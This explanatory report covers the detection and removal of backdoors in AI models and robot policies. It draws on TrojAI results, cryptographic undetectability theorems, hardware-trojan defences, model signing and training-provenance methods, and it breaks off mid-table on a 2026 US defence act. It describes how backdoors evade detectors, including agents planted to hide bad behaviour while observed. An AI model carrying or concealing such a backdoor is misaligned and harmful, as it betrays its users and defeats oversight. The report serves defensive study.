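Some agents were much harder to judge than others. The published percentages imply that 12 of the 17 detectors in the Colorful Memory analysis gave the wrong answer on the same agent, so running several detectors would not necessarily have helped. Detectors also tended to do worse on well-trained agents, and an attacker who wants people to use a policy has good reason to train it well. In the Safety Gymnasium round, detectors were right 84% of the time about agents with the highest success rates and 94% of the time about the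 rest.

### How far these agents are from a VLA

The Safety Gymnasium agents take up about one megabyte each, enough for roughly 260,000 weights at four bytes per weight. A VLA with seven billion weights is about 27,000 times larger. The agents also receive grid codes or distance readings instead of camera images, follow no language instructions, and control two wheels or choose among a few moves. A VLA must coordinate an arm and a gripper in scenes its developers never saw.

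The supply of labelled models is an equally important difference. For the Safety Gymnasium round, each team could study 80 agents that the evaluators had trained for the same task and labelled as clean or backdoored. TrojAI produced no comparable collection of VLAs, and making one would take a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues put the training time for one of their simpler models at five to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 288 labelled models in one image round would have needed 1,440 to 2,880 hours, and a VLA takes far more computing than an image classifier.

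The agent rounds, where the models do something similar to robot control, gave some of the best results in the programme. The language-model rounds ended with some of the worst, and those models resemble VLAs in size and internal design. It would therefore be unwise to cite only the agent results as evidence that an inspector could find a backdoor in a VLA.

### Weaker backdoors and unfamiliar models

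Many of TrojAI's planted backdoors were strong. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, programme manager Kristopher Reese estimated that some of the test models had attack success rates of 90% to 95%. An attacker might accept a lower rate if the backdoor left fewer traces.

The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In a round on botnet traffic, three detectors were right about 94% of the time when a model had learned from at least 15,000 poisoned examples, but only 62% of the time when there were fewer, and the second figure comes from seven models. In Colorful Memory, by contrast, detectors were slightly less accurate on agents whose backdoor worked every time (85%) than on the others (89%), though this gap could be due to chance.

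Detectors also became too specialised. NIST tested detectors from three successive image rounds on the models from the other two. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly in another, even though all three rounds involved the same general task. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did not generalise to the August 2020 or February 2021 models. Another team improved over time, and its last detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

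Within a round, several submissions did far better on the labelled models than on the hidden ones, a standard sign of overfitting. In the submissions it examined, NIST found little evidence that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. This supports the blind design, without which some of the overfitted detectors would have looked excellent.

Moving methods to another domain was harder still. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that works on images often fails on language, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. A vendor's claim that its scanner came top in a TrojAI image round would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on robot policies.

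### Natural trojans in clean models

A clean model can have an accidental trigger, like the white background that misled the robot arm in the bookshelf task. TrojAI's researchers call such learned shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker who finds one can exploit it much like a planted backdoor.

Natural patterns cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds any pattern that changes a model's answer, whether or not someone planted it. Ex-Ray, a method from the Purdue team, is meant to separate natural patterns from planted ones. It identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes of clean images, then checks whether the suspected trigger mostly adds those features. Suppose two people differ only in their noses. If a pattern makes a face-recognition model confuse them by imitating the second person's nose, it is probably natural. An unrelated yellow square that has the same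 effect is more likely to be planted. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing scanners improved the accuracy of one by 17% to 41%, another by 25% and the third by 2% to 15%.

The evaluators tried to keep such confusion out of the tests by training their models to be accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, and by leaving out models that missed their accuracy criteria. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme. Downloaded robot policies have not been selected this way, and some VLAs fail after small changes to a scene, so false alarms may be more common among them. This is an inference from how the evaluators chose their models.

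A natural trojan is still worth finding and fixing, but it isn't good evidence against the supplier.

The evaluators also tested whether an agent would learn on its own to hide bad behaviour while an observer was present and reveal it later. They did not see this arise naturally in their simple environments, although they could easily plant it.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI scored removal methods by a measure called fidelity:

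$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 90% to 9% and reduces ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is $0.9 \times 0.947$, or about 0.85. For a clean model, the evaluators set the first term to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the fidelity.

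The best results came from image classifiers. One SRI method compares the network's internal activity on each new input with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects the activity before the model gives its answer. The final report gives conflicting figures for the method's fidelity, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. The attack still worked about 7% of the time. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns if someone runs the model without the correction.

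Results for language models were poor. The highest fidelity in a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024 was 0.52. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Triggers still worked 66% of the time in the top entry, down from roughly 80% before the repair (the 80% is calculated from the scores). Another entry reduced the rate to about 40%, but its models then scored only 25% on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, no better than guessing.

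In the interview, Reese was more positive about distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and called it a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. The final report nevertheless concludes that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. For a robot, a repair that leaves one triggered failure in 14 may be useful as an extra precaution, but it hardly justifies accepting a checkpoint known to be backdoored.

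### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models were backdoored, which makes sense for a contest but not for a public website. Take an illustrative case in which one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. These rates are invented for the example. The chance that a flagged model is really backdoored is

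$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.999}\approx 0.9\%$$

In a collection of 100,000 models, the detector would flag 90 backdoored models and 9,990 clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models are backdoored, 90% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases, because ROC-AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are true to 7.5% if the two detectors made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, since a natural trojan could mislead both.

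For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To be reasonably sure that a detector was that good, an evaluator would need to test it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The Safety Gymnasium round had 80 hidden agents. If half were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those 40 could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 7%.

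A pass is more informative in this example, because only 10 of the 89,920 models that pass are backdoored, or about one in 9,000. But the calculation assumes that the detector misses backdoors at random. A careful attacker would test a model against published detectors before releasing it, so the backdoored models that pass may be the most dangerous.

An alarm is thus a reason to look more closely at the model. Trigger inversion helps more with this because it produces a suspected trigger that an engineer can show to the robot in simulation, while weight analysis gives only a probability. One TrojAI team suggests screening many models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

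Few robot developers could do this work alone. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like an organisation to act as a kind of "Underwriters Lab" for AI models and examine them before the government buys them. The name refers to the American company that tests the safety of electrical products. Such a laboratory could spread the cost of building reference models over many buyers. A popular checkpoint would need only one thorough inspection, provided every buyer then received exactly the same file.

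## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found, and protection without detection

TrojAI's detectors failed on the programme's last set of large language models, though a better detector might succeed. For certain models, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find every backdoor if some widely held assumptions are true. A buyer may therefore need protection that doesn't depend on detection. Theorists have proposed ways to neutralise hidden backdoors, and chip researchers have two methods that limit what an untrusted foundry can do, whether or not it has planted a trojan.

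### Two kinds of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, and anyone with the key can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details. The company could sell this as a service.

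Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. A tester $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power as the problem grows. An efficient detector would then raise the alarm about as often for clean models as for backdoored ones, and its ROC-AUC would be about 0.5, no better than guessing.

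The paper has results for two versions of the definition. The tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs in the weaker, black-box version, but can read every weight in the stronger, white-box version.

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
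| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with many dimensions, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random measurements. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice and sparse PCA problems are hard, and a fast algorithm for one of these problems would remove the guarantee that depends on its difficulty.

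The query-only backdoor also matters for trigger inversion because even someone who has the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the change to the network itself, so an inspector might notice the change without being able to trigger the backdoor. TrojAI excluded backdoors of this general type, which change a network's structure.

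The backdoors that an inspector cannot see in the weights have the opposite weakness, because anyone who compares one triggered input with the original can work out how to trigger the model again.

### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, which is true if detection means catching every possible backdoor. Their theorems show that, for the models covered, a sufficiently skilled attacker can evade any efficient detector. They do not show that the backdoors attackers actually use are hard to find, and TrojAI's detectors found many of the ones its evaluators planted.

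The attacker in these theorems also controls the training, which gives them much more power than someone who can only contribute demonstrations to a public collection. The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet the stronger definition of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can detect their traces.

The query-only theorem covers classifiers, which output a label, but its argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so something similar may well hold for robot policies, which output movements. If so, a buyer who only runs a policy on test tasks could not rule out a backdoor, however many tasks they tried. This extension to policies is an inference. A buyer who can read the weights is in a better position.

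The weight-reading theorems are much narrower. They apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where only the final layer learns from data. A VLA has many layers, and training changes nearly all of them.

Researchers have since extended the results to more realistic models. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues covered general neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique impractical and extends the sparse-PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. The result for transformers, the type of network used in most language models and VLAs, is partial. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen,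 Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), earlier researchers built backdoors into transformer language models that no efficient tester could trigger, even with the weights, but a tester might still detect that the model had been altered.

The newest theorem does not limit the tester's computing power at all. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider deep networks that meet three conditions:

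- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that reduces $n$ inputs to $m$ values.
- In the later layers, small changes going in cannot cause very large changes coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

For these networks, a tester's alarm rates on backdoored and clean models differ by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The key lets its owner turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Nobody without the key can feasibly find such a pair, although this part does depend on cryptographic assumptions.

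Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 results, which they credit two other researchers with pointing out. In the version based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even if it is undetectable.

The researchers' guarantee is useful only when the first layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. Keeping the difference in alarm rates below about 1% would require 10,000 times as many inputs as first-layer outputs. Their demonstration used clothing images with 784 pixels ($n$) and a first layer with 256 outputs ($m$), so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57 and the theorem guarantees very little. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the key produced matches 200 to 400 million times closer than the best of three other algorithms. But the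 theorem does not apply to a backdoor that strong, and the researchers only conjecture that efficient testers would still fail to detect it.

A VLA does not meet these conditions. The second condition prevents later layers from compressing their input, so the demonstration network produced a long list of numbers for each image instead of choosing one of ten clothing labels. A VLA has to compress whole images into a few joint movements. The theorems have moved closer to real systems in four years, but none of these results covers a VLA.

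### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender who watches the model in use has an easier task, because the trigger eventually has to appear. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model that answers yes or no, and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
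3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the clean model on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The outcome depends on how flexible the attacker's type of model is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

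$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than one in the VC dimension.

The winning strategy is to train new models on the suspect model's outputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender collects the suspect model's outputs on 200,000 random inputs. The chance that any of these outputs is altered is at most 20%, so a new model trained on them will usually behave like the clean one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes the new models' majority output on the input in question, and rejects that input if the majority output differs from the suspect model's. With enough repetitions, this strategy wins at least about 98.5% of games.

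The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but it becomes practical for types of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs have an even faster defence, which only checks whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence of this kind works for every network.

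The hardest condition to meet outside the game is that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues include it because otherwise the attacker could win too easily. In the published attacks on robot policies, the attackers chose their own triggers. A network's VC dimension also generally grows with its number of weights, so for a policy with billions of weights the guarantee would probably apply only to extraordinarily rare triggers, far rarer than a coloured mug on a table.

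Like TrustVLA and TMT, the decision-tree defence looks at how a model reached its answer. No theorem guarantees that such checks work on neural networks, and an example from a simpler system suggests they can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a clean one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A program that searches a chip design for rarely active signals would find nothing unusual in it.

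### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach adapts a 1980s method for using unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some unknown inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the two results. The program no longer receives the original question, so an error on that question does no harm. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

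A similar method works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each alone looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will almost certainly be right about both, so the defender extends the line through those two answers to get the answer for the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

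This works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and the defender only needs to query the model. The result is close to what a clean model would have given, though it may not be the true answer. The security assumption is about the task rather than the supplier. The defender still has to confirm with an ordinary test that the model is accurate on average.

The conditions on the task are strict:

| Method | True answers must be close to | Inputs must be | What it produces |
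|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree | Evenly distributed strings of bits | A whole clean model |
| Local, linear | A linear function | Evenly distributed over a known convex region | One clean answer at a time |
| Local, polynomial | A polynomial | Drawn from a known distribution | One clean answer at a time |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple on-off patterns, none of which contributes too little to pick out.

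Robot control meets none of these conditions. Camera images are not evenly distributed over all possible images, and the right movement is not a linear function of the pixels. The basic linear method can also multiply the model's errors by 20 times the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the errors could grow about three million times. To guarantee a movement to within a centimetre, the original model would have to be accurate to about three nanometres. A refined version magnifies errors less if the errors in the true answers are random rather than malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems in future.

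The 2022 paper suggested a simpler defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor triggered by a very small change to the input, but only if the noise is larger than that change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger change, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. In the AttackVLA tests, noise did little to stop OpenVLA's backdoor.

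### Splitting a chip between two foundries

Chip designers can withhold information from a foundry so that it doesn't know where to put a trojan. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted foundry, which can be much less advanced, adds the remaining wiring. According to *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), the first foundry sees a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the second sees wiring without knowing what it connects.

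*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a paper that two American universities sent to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA later funded much of the research. Several teams have made working chips this way, with almost no faults and a reported performance loss of about 5%.

The practical obstacles are larger than you would expect from that figure. Two foundries have to cooperate, and their processes have to be compatible enough for the second foundry's connections to land accurately on the first one's wires. Splitting the chip lower down hides more of the design, but memory blocks typically use four or five layers of wiring, so the designer may have to redesign them for a split below that level. If the two processes differ greatly, routing the remaining wires can become impossible.

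It is also unclear how much the split conceals. Design software usually puts connected cells close together, which gives the first foundry clues about the missing wires. In 2013 one team recovered an average of 96% of the hidden connections in small benchmark circuits with up to about 3,500 gates. In 2016 another team recovered at most 5.5% on a circuit with 847,000 gates, even though it assumed the attacker also had the netlist. In 2019 researchers using a different approach reconstructed a circuit with about 94,000 gates that was logically equivalent to the original. Perez and Pagliarini emphasise this disagreement and consider the security of a simple split unsettled.

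*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) describes a more secure version, in which the circuit works only with a secret key that the trusted foundry builds into the upper wiring. Unlike earlier schemes, this version has a formal proof of security against an attacker at the first foundry.

Split manufacturing cannot stop a malicious designer or block vendor, and it relies on a trusted company for assembly and testing, so it protects only wafer fabrication, which Coleman's panel considered one of the less risky stages. Even there, it might not stop a foundry that only wanted to make chips fail early, because the foundry might not need to know what the circuit does.

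### Checking every answer from an untrusted chip

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to use a custom chip (an ASIC) made by an untrusted foundry that can see the whole design. While running, this fast chip must send a proof with each answer that it did the intended calculation. A slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof and rejects the answer if the check fails.

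Checking has to take less work than repeating the calculation, or the trusted chip could simply do everything itself. The system, called Zebra, treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip starts from the claimed output and asks unpredictable questions about the layer before it, then the layer before that, until it reaches the input, which it already knows. An untrusted chip that gave a wrong answer would have to keep all its later replies consistent with it. The chance that a wrong answer passes is less than

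$$\frac{\lceil \log_2 |y| \rceil + 5d\log_2 G}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of outputs, $d$ the number of layers, $G$ the number of operations in each layer and $|\mathbb{F}|$ the size of the number system. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, as many outputs and a number system of about $2^{63}$ values, this is about $1.5\times10^{-16}$. The guarantee covers any trojan in the untrusted chip that changes an answer, including one made by altering the doping, and nobody has to know the trigger.

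Zebra's overhead is high. Wahby and colleagues compared it with doing the whole calculation on a trusted chip made with an old 350 nm process. Zebra used a trusted chip made with the same process, plus an untrusted 7 nm chip. It needed fewer resources than the trusted chip alone only when the two processes were more than a decade apart and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations. On large versions of a transform used in signal processing, it was two to three times better. But even where Zebra beat the trusted chip alone, it needed orders of magnitude more resources than the untrusted chip without checks. For the 1,024-point transform, Zebra's trusted chip used over 99% of the energy.

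Zebra also needed someone to prepare data for the trusted chip in advance and deliver it regularly on a hard drive. Several of the same researchers called this assumption "preposterous" a year later. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) built a successor, Giraffe, and counted the preparation as part of its overhead. Giraffe broke even when the chip ran about 30 copies of the same calculation on different inputs, and it could handle calculations 500 times larger than Zebra. It still needed a large gap between the two manufacturing processes and calculations made up mostly of additions and multiplications.

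Both systems assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the trusted one. A trojan could leak a secret by radio without giving a wrong answer, so the proofs would not reveal it. The operator also needs a safe response when a check fails, because the trusted chip can reject a wrong answer but does not correct it.

### What would count as a right answer for a robot

Zebra can check a signal-processing transform because each input has one mathematically correct output. If the design itself contains a trojan, the "correct" output includes the trojan's effects, and the proof will pass.

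The only complete definition of a robot policy's calculation is the policy's own network. A proof could show that a computer ran a particular set of weights on a given camera image and reported the result correctly. This would help against a trojan in the robot's processor, like the one Clements and Lao studied, or a remote server that secretly switched to another model. But it would not show that the weights are benign. If a trigger makes a backdoored policy reach for a knife, the checker has to accept the movement, because it is exactly what the weights produce.

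Comparing two independent products does not solve this either. Wahby and colleagues mention ordering the same chip from two foundries and comparing the outputs, but this fails if the foundries conspire. With robot policies, a disagreement would also not show that either policy has a backdoor, because two policies without backdoors can pick up the same cup by different routes.

A separate controller that limits the arm's speed checks part of what makes an action correct, and it needs no cryptography. But it would not stop the robot from picking up the wrong object at a normal speed. A rule to prevent that would have to define the right object for each instruction and scene.

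Proofs about training have a similar limit. A supplier might prove that it ran an agreed training program on an agreed dataset. The 2022 paper shows that this is not enough, because for some models a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. The buyer could provide those numbers or generate them jointly with the supplier. Even then, if the agreed dataset contained poisoned demonstrations, a policy trained honestly on it would learn from them, and the proof would be valid.

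## Signed checkpoints, training records and US defence procurement rules

Inspecting a checkpoint cannot rule out a backdoor, so a buyer may also want to know where the file came from and how the supplier made it. This evidence, called provenance, ranges from a signature on the finished file to a log of the whole training run. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys, and those rules could eventually require suppliers to keep such evidence.

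### Hashing and signing a checkpoint

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. A policy with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but its hash fits in 64 characters. Changing one weight gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash.

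A hash is little use if the buyer gets it from the same website as the checkpoint, because an intruder who replaced one could replace the other. A digital signature deals with this problem because the supplier signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a whole bundle of files, including weights, configuration files and datasets. The signing program first writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. It then signs the manifest:

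$$M = \{(\text{path}_i,\, H(f_i))\}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, M)$$

Here $f_i$ is a file, $H$ the hash function, $M$ the manifest and $\sigma$ the signature. The buyer's program uses the public key to check that $\sigma$ matches $M$. It then hashes every downloaded file and compares the hashes with those in $M$. Covering the whole bundle matters for a robot because a settings file may determine how the software scales the model's outputs into joint movements.

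The type of key determines how much a signature reveals about the signer. The format accepts company certificates, certificates that suppliers issue to themselves, and bare keys, which have no name attached, so the buyer has to find out separately who owns them. The format also works with Sigstore, a service that lets suppliers sign by logging in to an existing account. The buyer then specifies the expected identity, and the check fails if anyone else signed.

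NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing format NVIDIA uses, reports that Google's Kaggle site is adopting it too.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that they have not changed since. This protects against someone who takes over a hosting account and swaps the checkpoint, unless the intruder can also sign as the supplier. Signatures could also support the testing laboratory that TrojAI's programme manager proposed, because every buyer could confirm that they had the file the laboratory inspected.

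A signature on a checkpoint does not show that the weights were clean when the supplier signed them. Suppose a robotics company downloads a backdoored base model, fine-tunes it on its own demonstrations and signs the result. Zhou and colleagues found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning, so the company could sign a dangerous policy without knowing it. A dishonest supplier could also do this deliberately. The signature remains mathematically valid even after someone discovers the backdoor, so buyers need another way to learn that the supplier has withdrawn the file.

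A computer can hash a checkpoint in minutes and detect any change, whereas imaging a chip takes many hours and can still miss changes. But the chip inspector has the harder task of finding changes made during manufacture, and can compare the chip with a design from before manufacture. A signed manifest describes the finished checkpoint, so it gives the buyer a golden reference for checking delivery but not training.

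### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a robot policy, it might name the base checkpoint, the datasets, their versions and the training software. CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for these lists, and both can describe models and datasets as well as software.

The list is most useful after someone finds a problem. If an auditor discovers poisoned demonstrations in a public dataset, every developer with a good bill of materials can quickly check whether a policy used it. This only works if the list is detailed enough. If an entry names only a merged community collection, for example, a buyer cannot tell whose recordings are in it.

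In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's history without any cryptographic check. This is a little harsh, since a bill of materials in either format can contain file hashes and its author can sign it. But the signature proves only who made the statement, so a supplier that left out a dataset, by mistake or on purpose, could still produce a correctly signed list.

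Sharif also notes that signing a model file does not cover the provenance of its training data. The signing format has an optional space for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add training-data sources, the model version and the hardware used. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the broader aim of tamper-proof records for machine learning. Such records would make it harder to rewrite a model's history later, but their accuracy would still depend on the first entry being true.

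### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

The most direct official advice on training data is *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2025. The agencies advise developers to use reliable sources, track where data came from, check its hashes in storage and after transfer, and sign authorised revisions. They also recommend encryption, access controls, trusted computing infrastructure and repeated risk assessments.

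For large collections gathered from the web, the agencies suggest that curators publish a hash of each item and that users discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This guards against someone who takes over a web address and changes its content after the curator has reviewed it. For robot data, the same check would reveal a recording that someone had replaced after publication, but not one that was malicious when the contributor first uploaded it.

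For buyers who receive a model instead of data, the agencies also want the developer of a foundation model (a general model that others build on) to give assurances about its data sources and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that had never looked for poisoned demonstrations could sign it truthfully.

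### Showing how a checkpoint was trained

A supplier could offer stronger evidence by showing that the declared data and training procedure produced the checkpoint. The obvious test is to repeat the training and compare the weights. If they matched exactly, the buyer would know that the supplier had not secretly added data or edited the weights.

In practice, two runs of the same training usually give different results, even when nobody has tampered with either. Computers round numbers during arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a sum among thousands of units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between processor types and even between runs. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so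 these tiny differences grow.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it, but the records could also serve a buyer. The supplier saves the weights $W_t$ at regular intervals, together with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier starts from one saved version, repeats the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts that part of the record if

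$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for rounding differences, which have little time to grow because each segment starts from a saved version. To reduce computation, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most.

Storage alone is a burden, since a developer who fine-tuned a 14-gigabyte policy for 10,000 steps and saved it every 100 steps would have to keep 1.4 terabytes of weights. A verifier who reran only ten of 1,000 training segments, chosen at random, would also have a 99% chance of missing a supplier's cheating if it were confined to one segment.

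More seriously, people can forge the records. *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported that a forger could produce an acceptable record with less work than honest training. Several of the method's inventors then found forgeries that took less work still and succeeded more reliably. Their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises weights. The tolerance is a particular concern for backdoors, because TrojAI researchers found that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes in a large network. These papers did not test whether a backdoor could fit within a realistic tolerance.

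Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their system calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds the results. Where a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two processors might round it differently, the supplier records the direction of rounding and the auditor follows the record. The system produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. However, the auditor must repeat the training with all of the data and must not be colluding with the supplier. A VLA with seven billion weights is about 60 times larger than their biggest model.

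A cryptographic proof of training lets a buyer check the training without repeating it, and can keep the data secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, Kaizen. A buyer can check its proof in 130 milliseconds, but for an image classifier with 10 million weights, producing the proof took 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one step for a seven-billion-weight policy would take about a week.

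Some processors can instead sign a statement about which program they ran. This takes much less computation, but the buyer has to trust the processor and its manufacturer, and a hardware trojan in the processor could make the statement unreliable.

Even a perfect training record does not make poisoned data safe. Verified training would still restrict an attacker, because a buyer could insist on a standard procedure and so remove the control over fine-tuning that the attacker had in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But poisoned data did serious harm in those tests even with ordinary training, so someone has to review the demonstrations too. With a record of exactly which demonstrations the supplier used, the reviewer at least knows which ones to check.

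### Three sections of the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly US defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. Its Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 are relevant to this problem (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Poisoning and tampering | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide AI security policy and a review of current practice | Names model tampering and supply chain attacks | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
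| 1513 | A security framework, then rules for contractors | Names data poisoning and adversarial tampering | Progress update by 16 June 2026, none for the framework or the rules |
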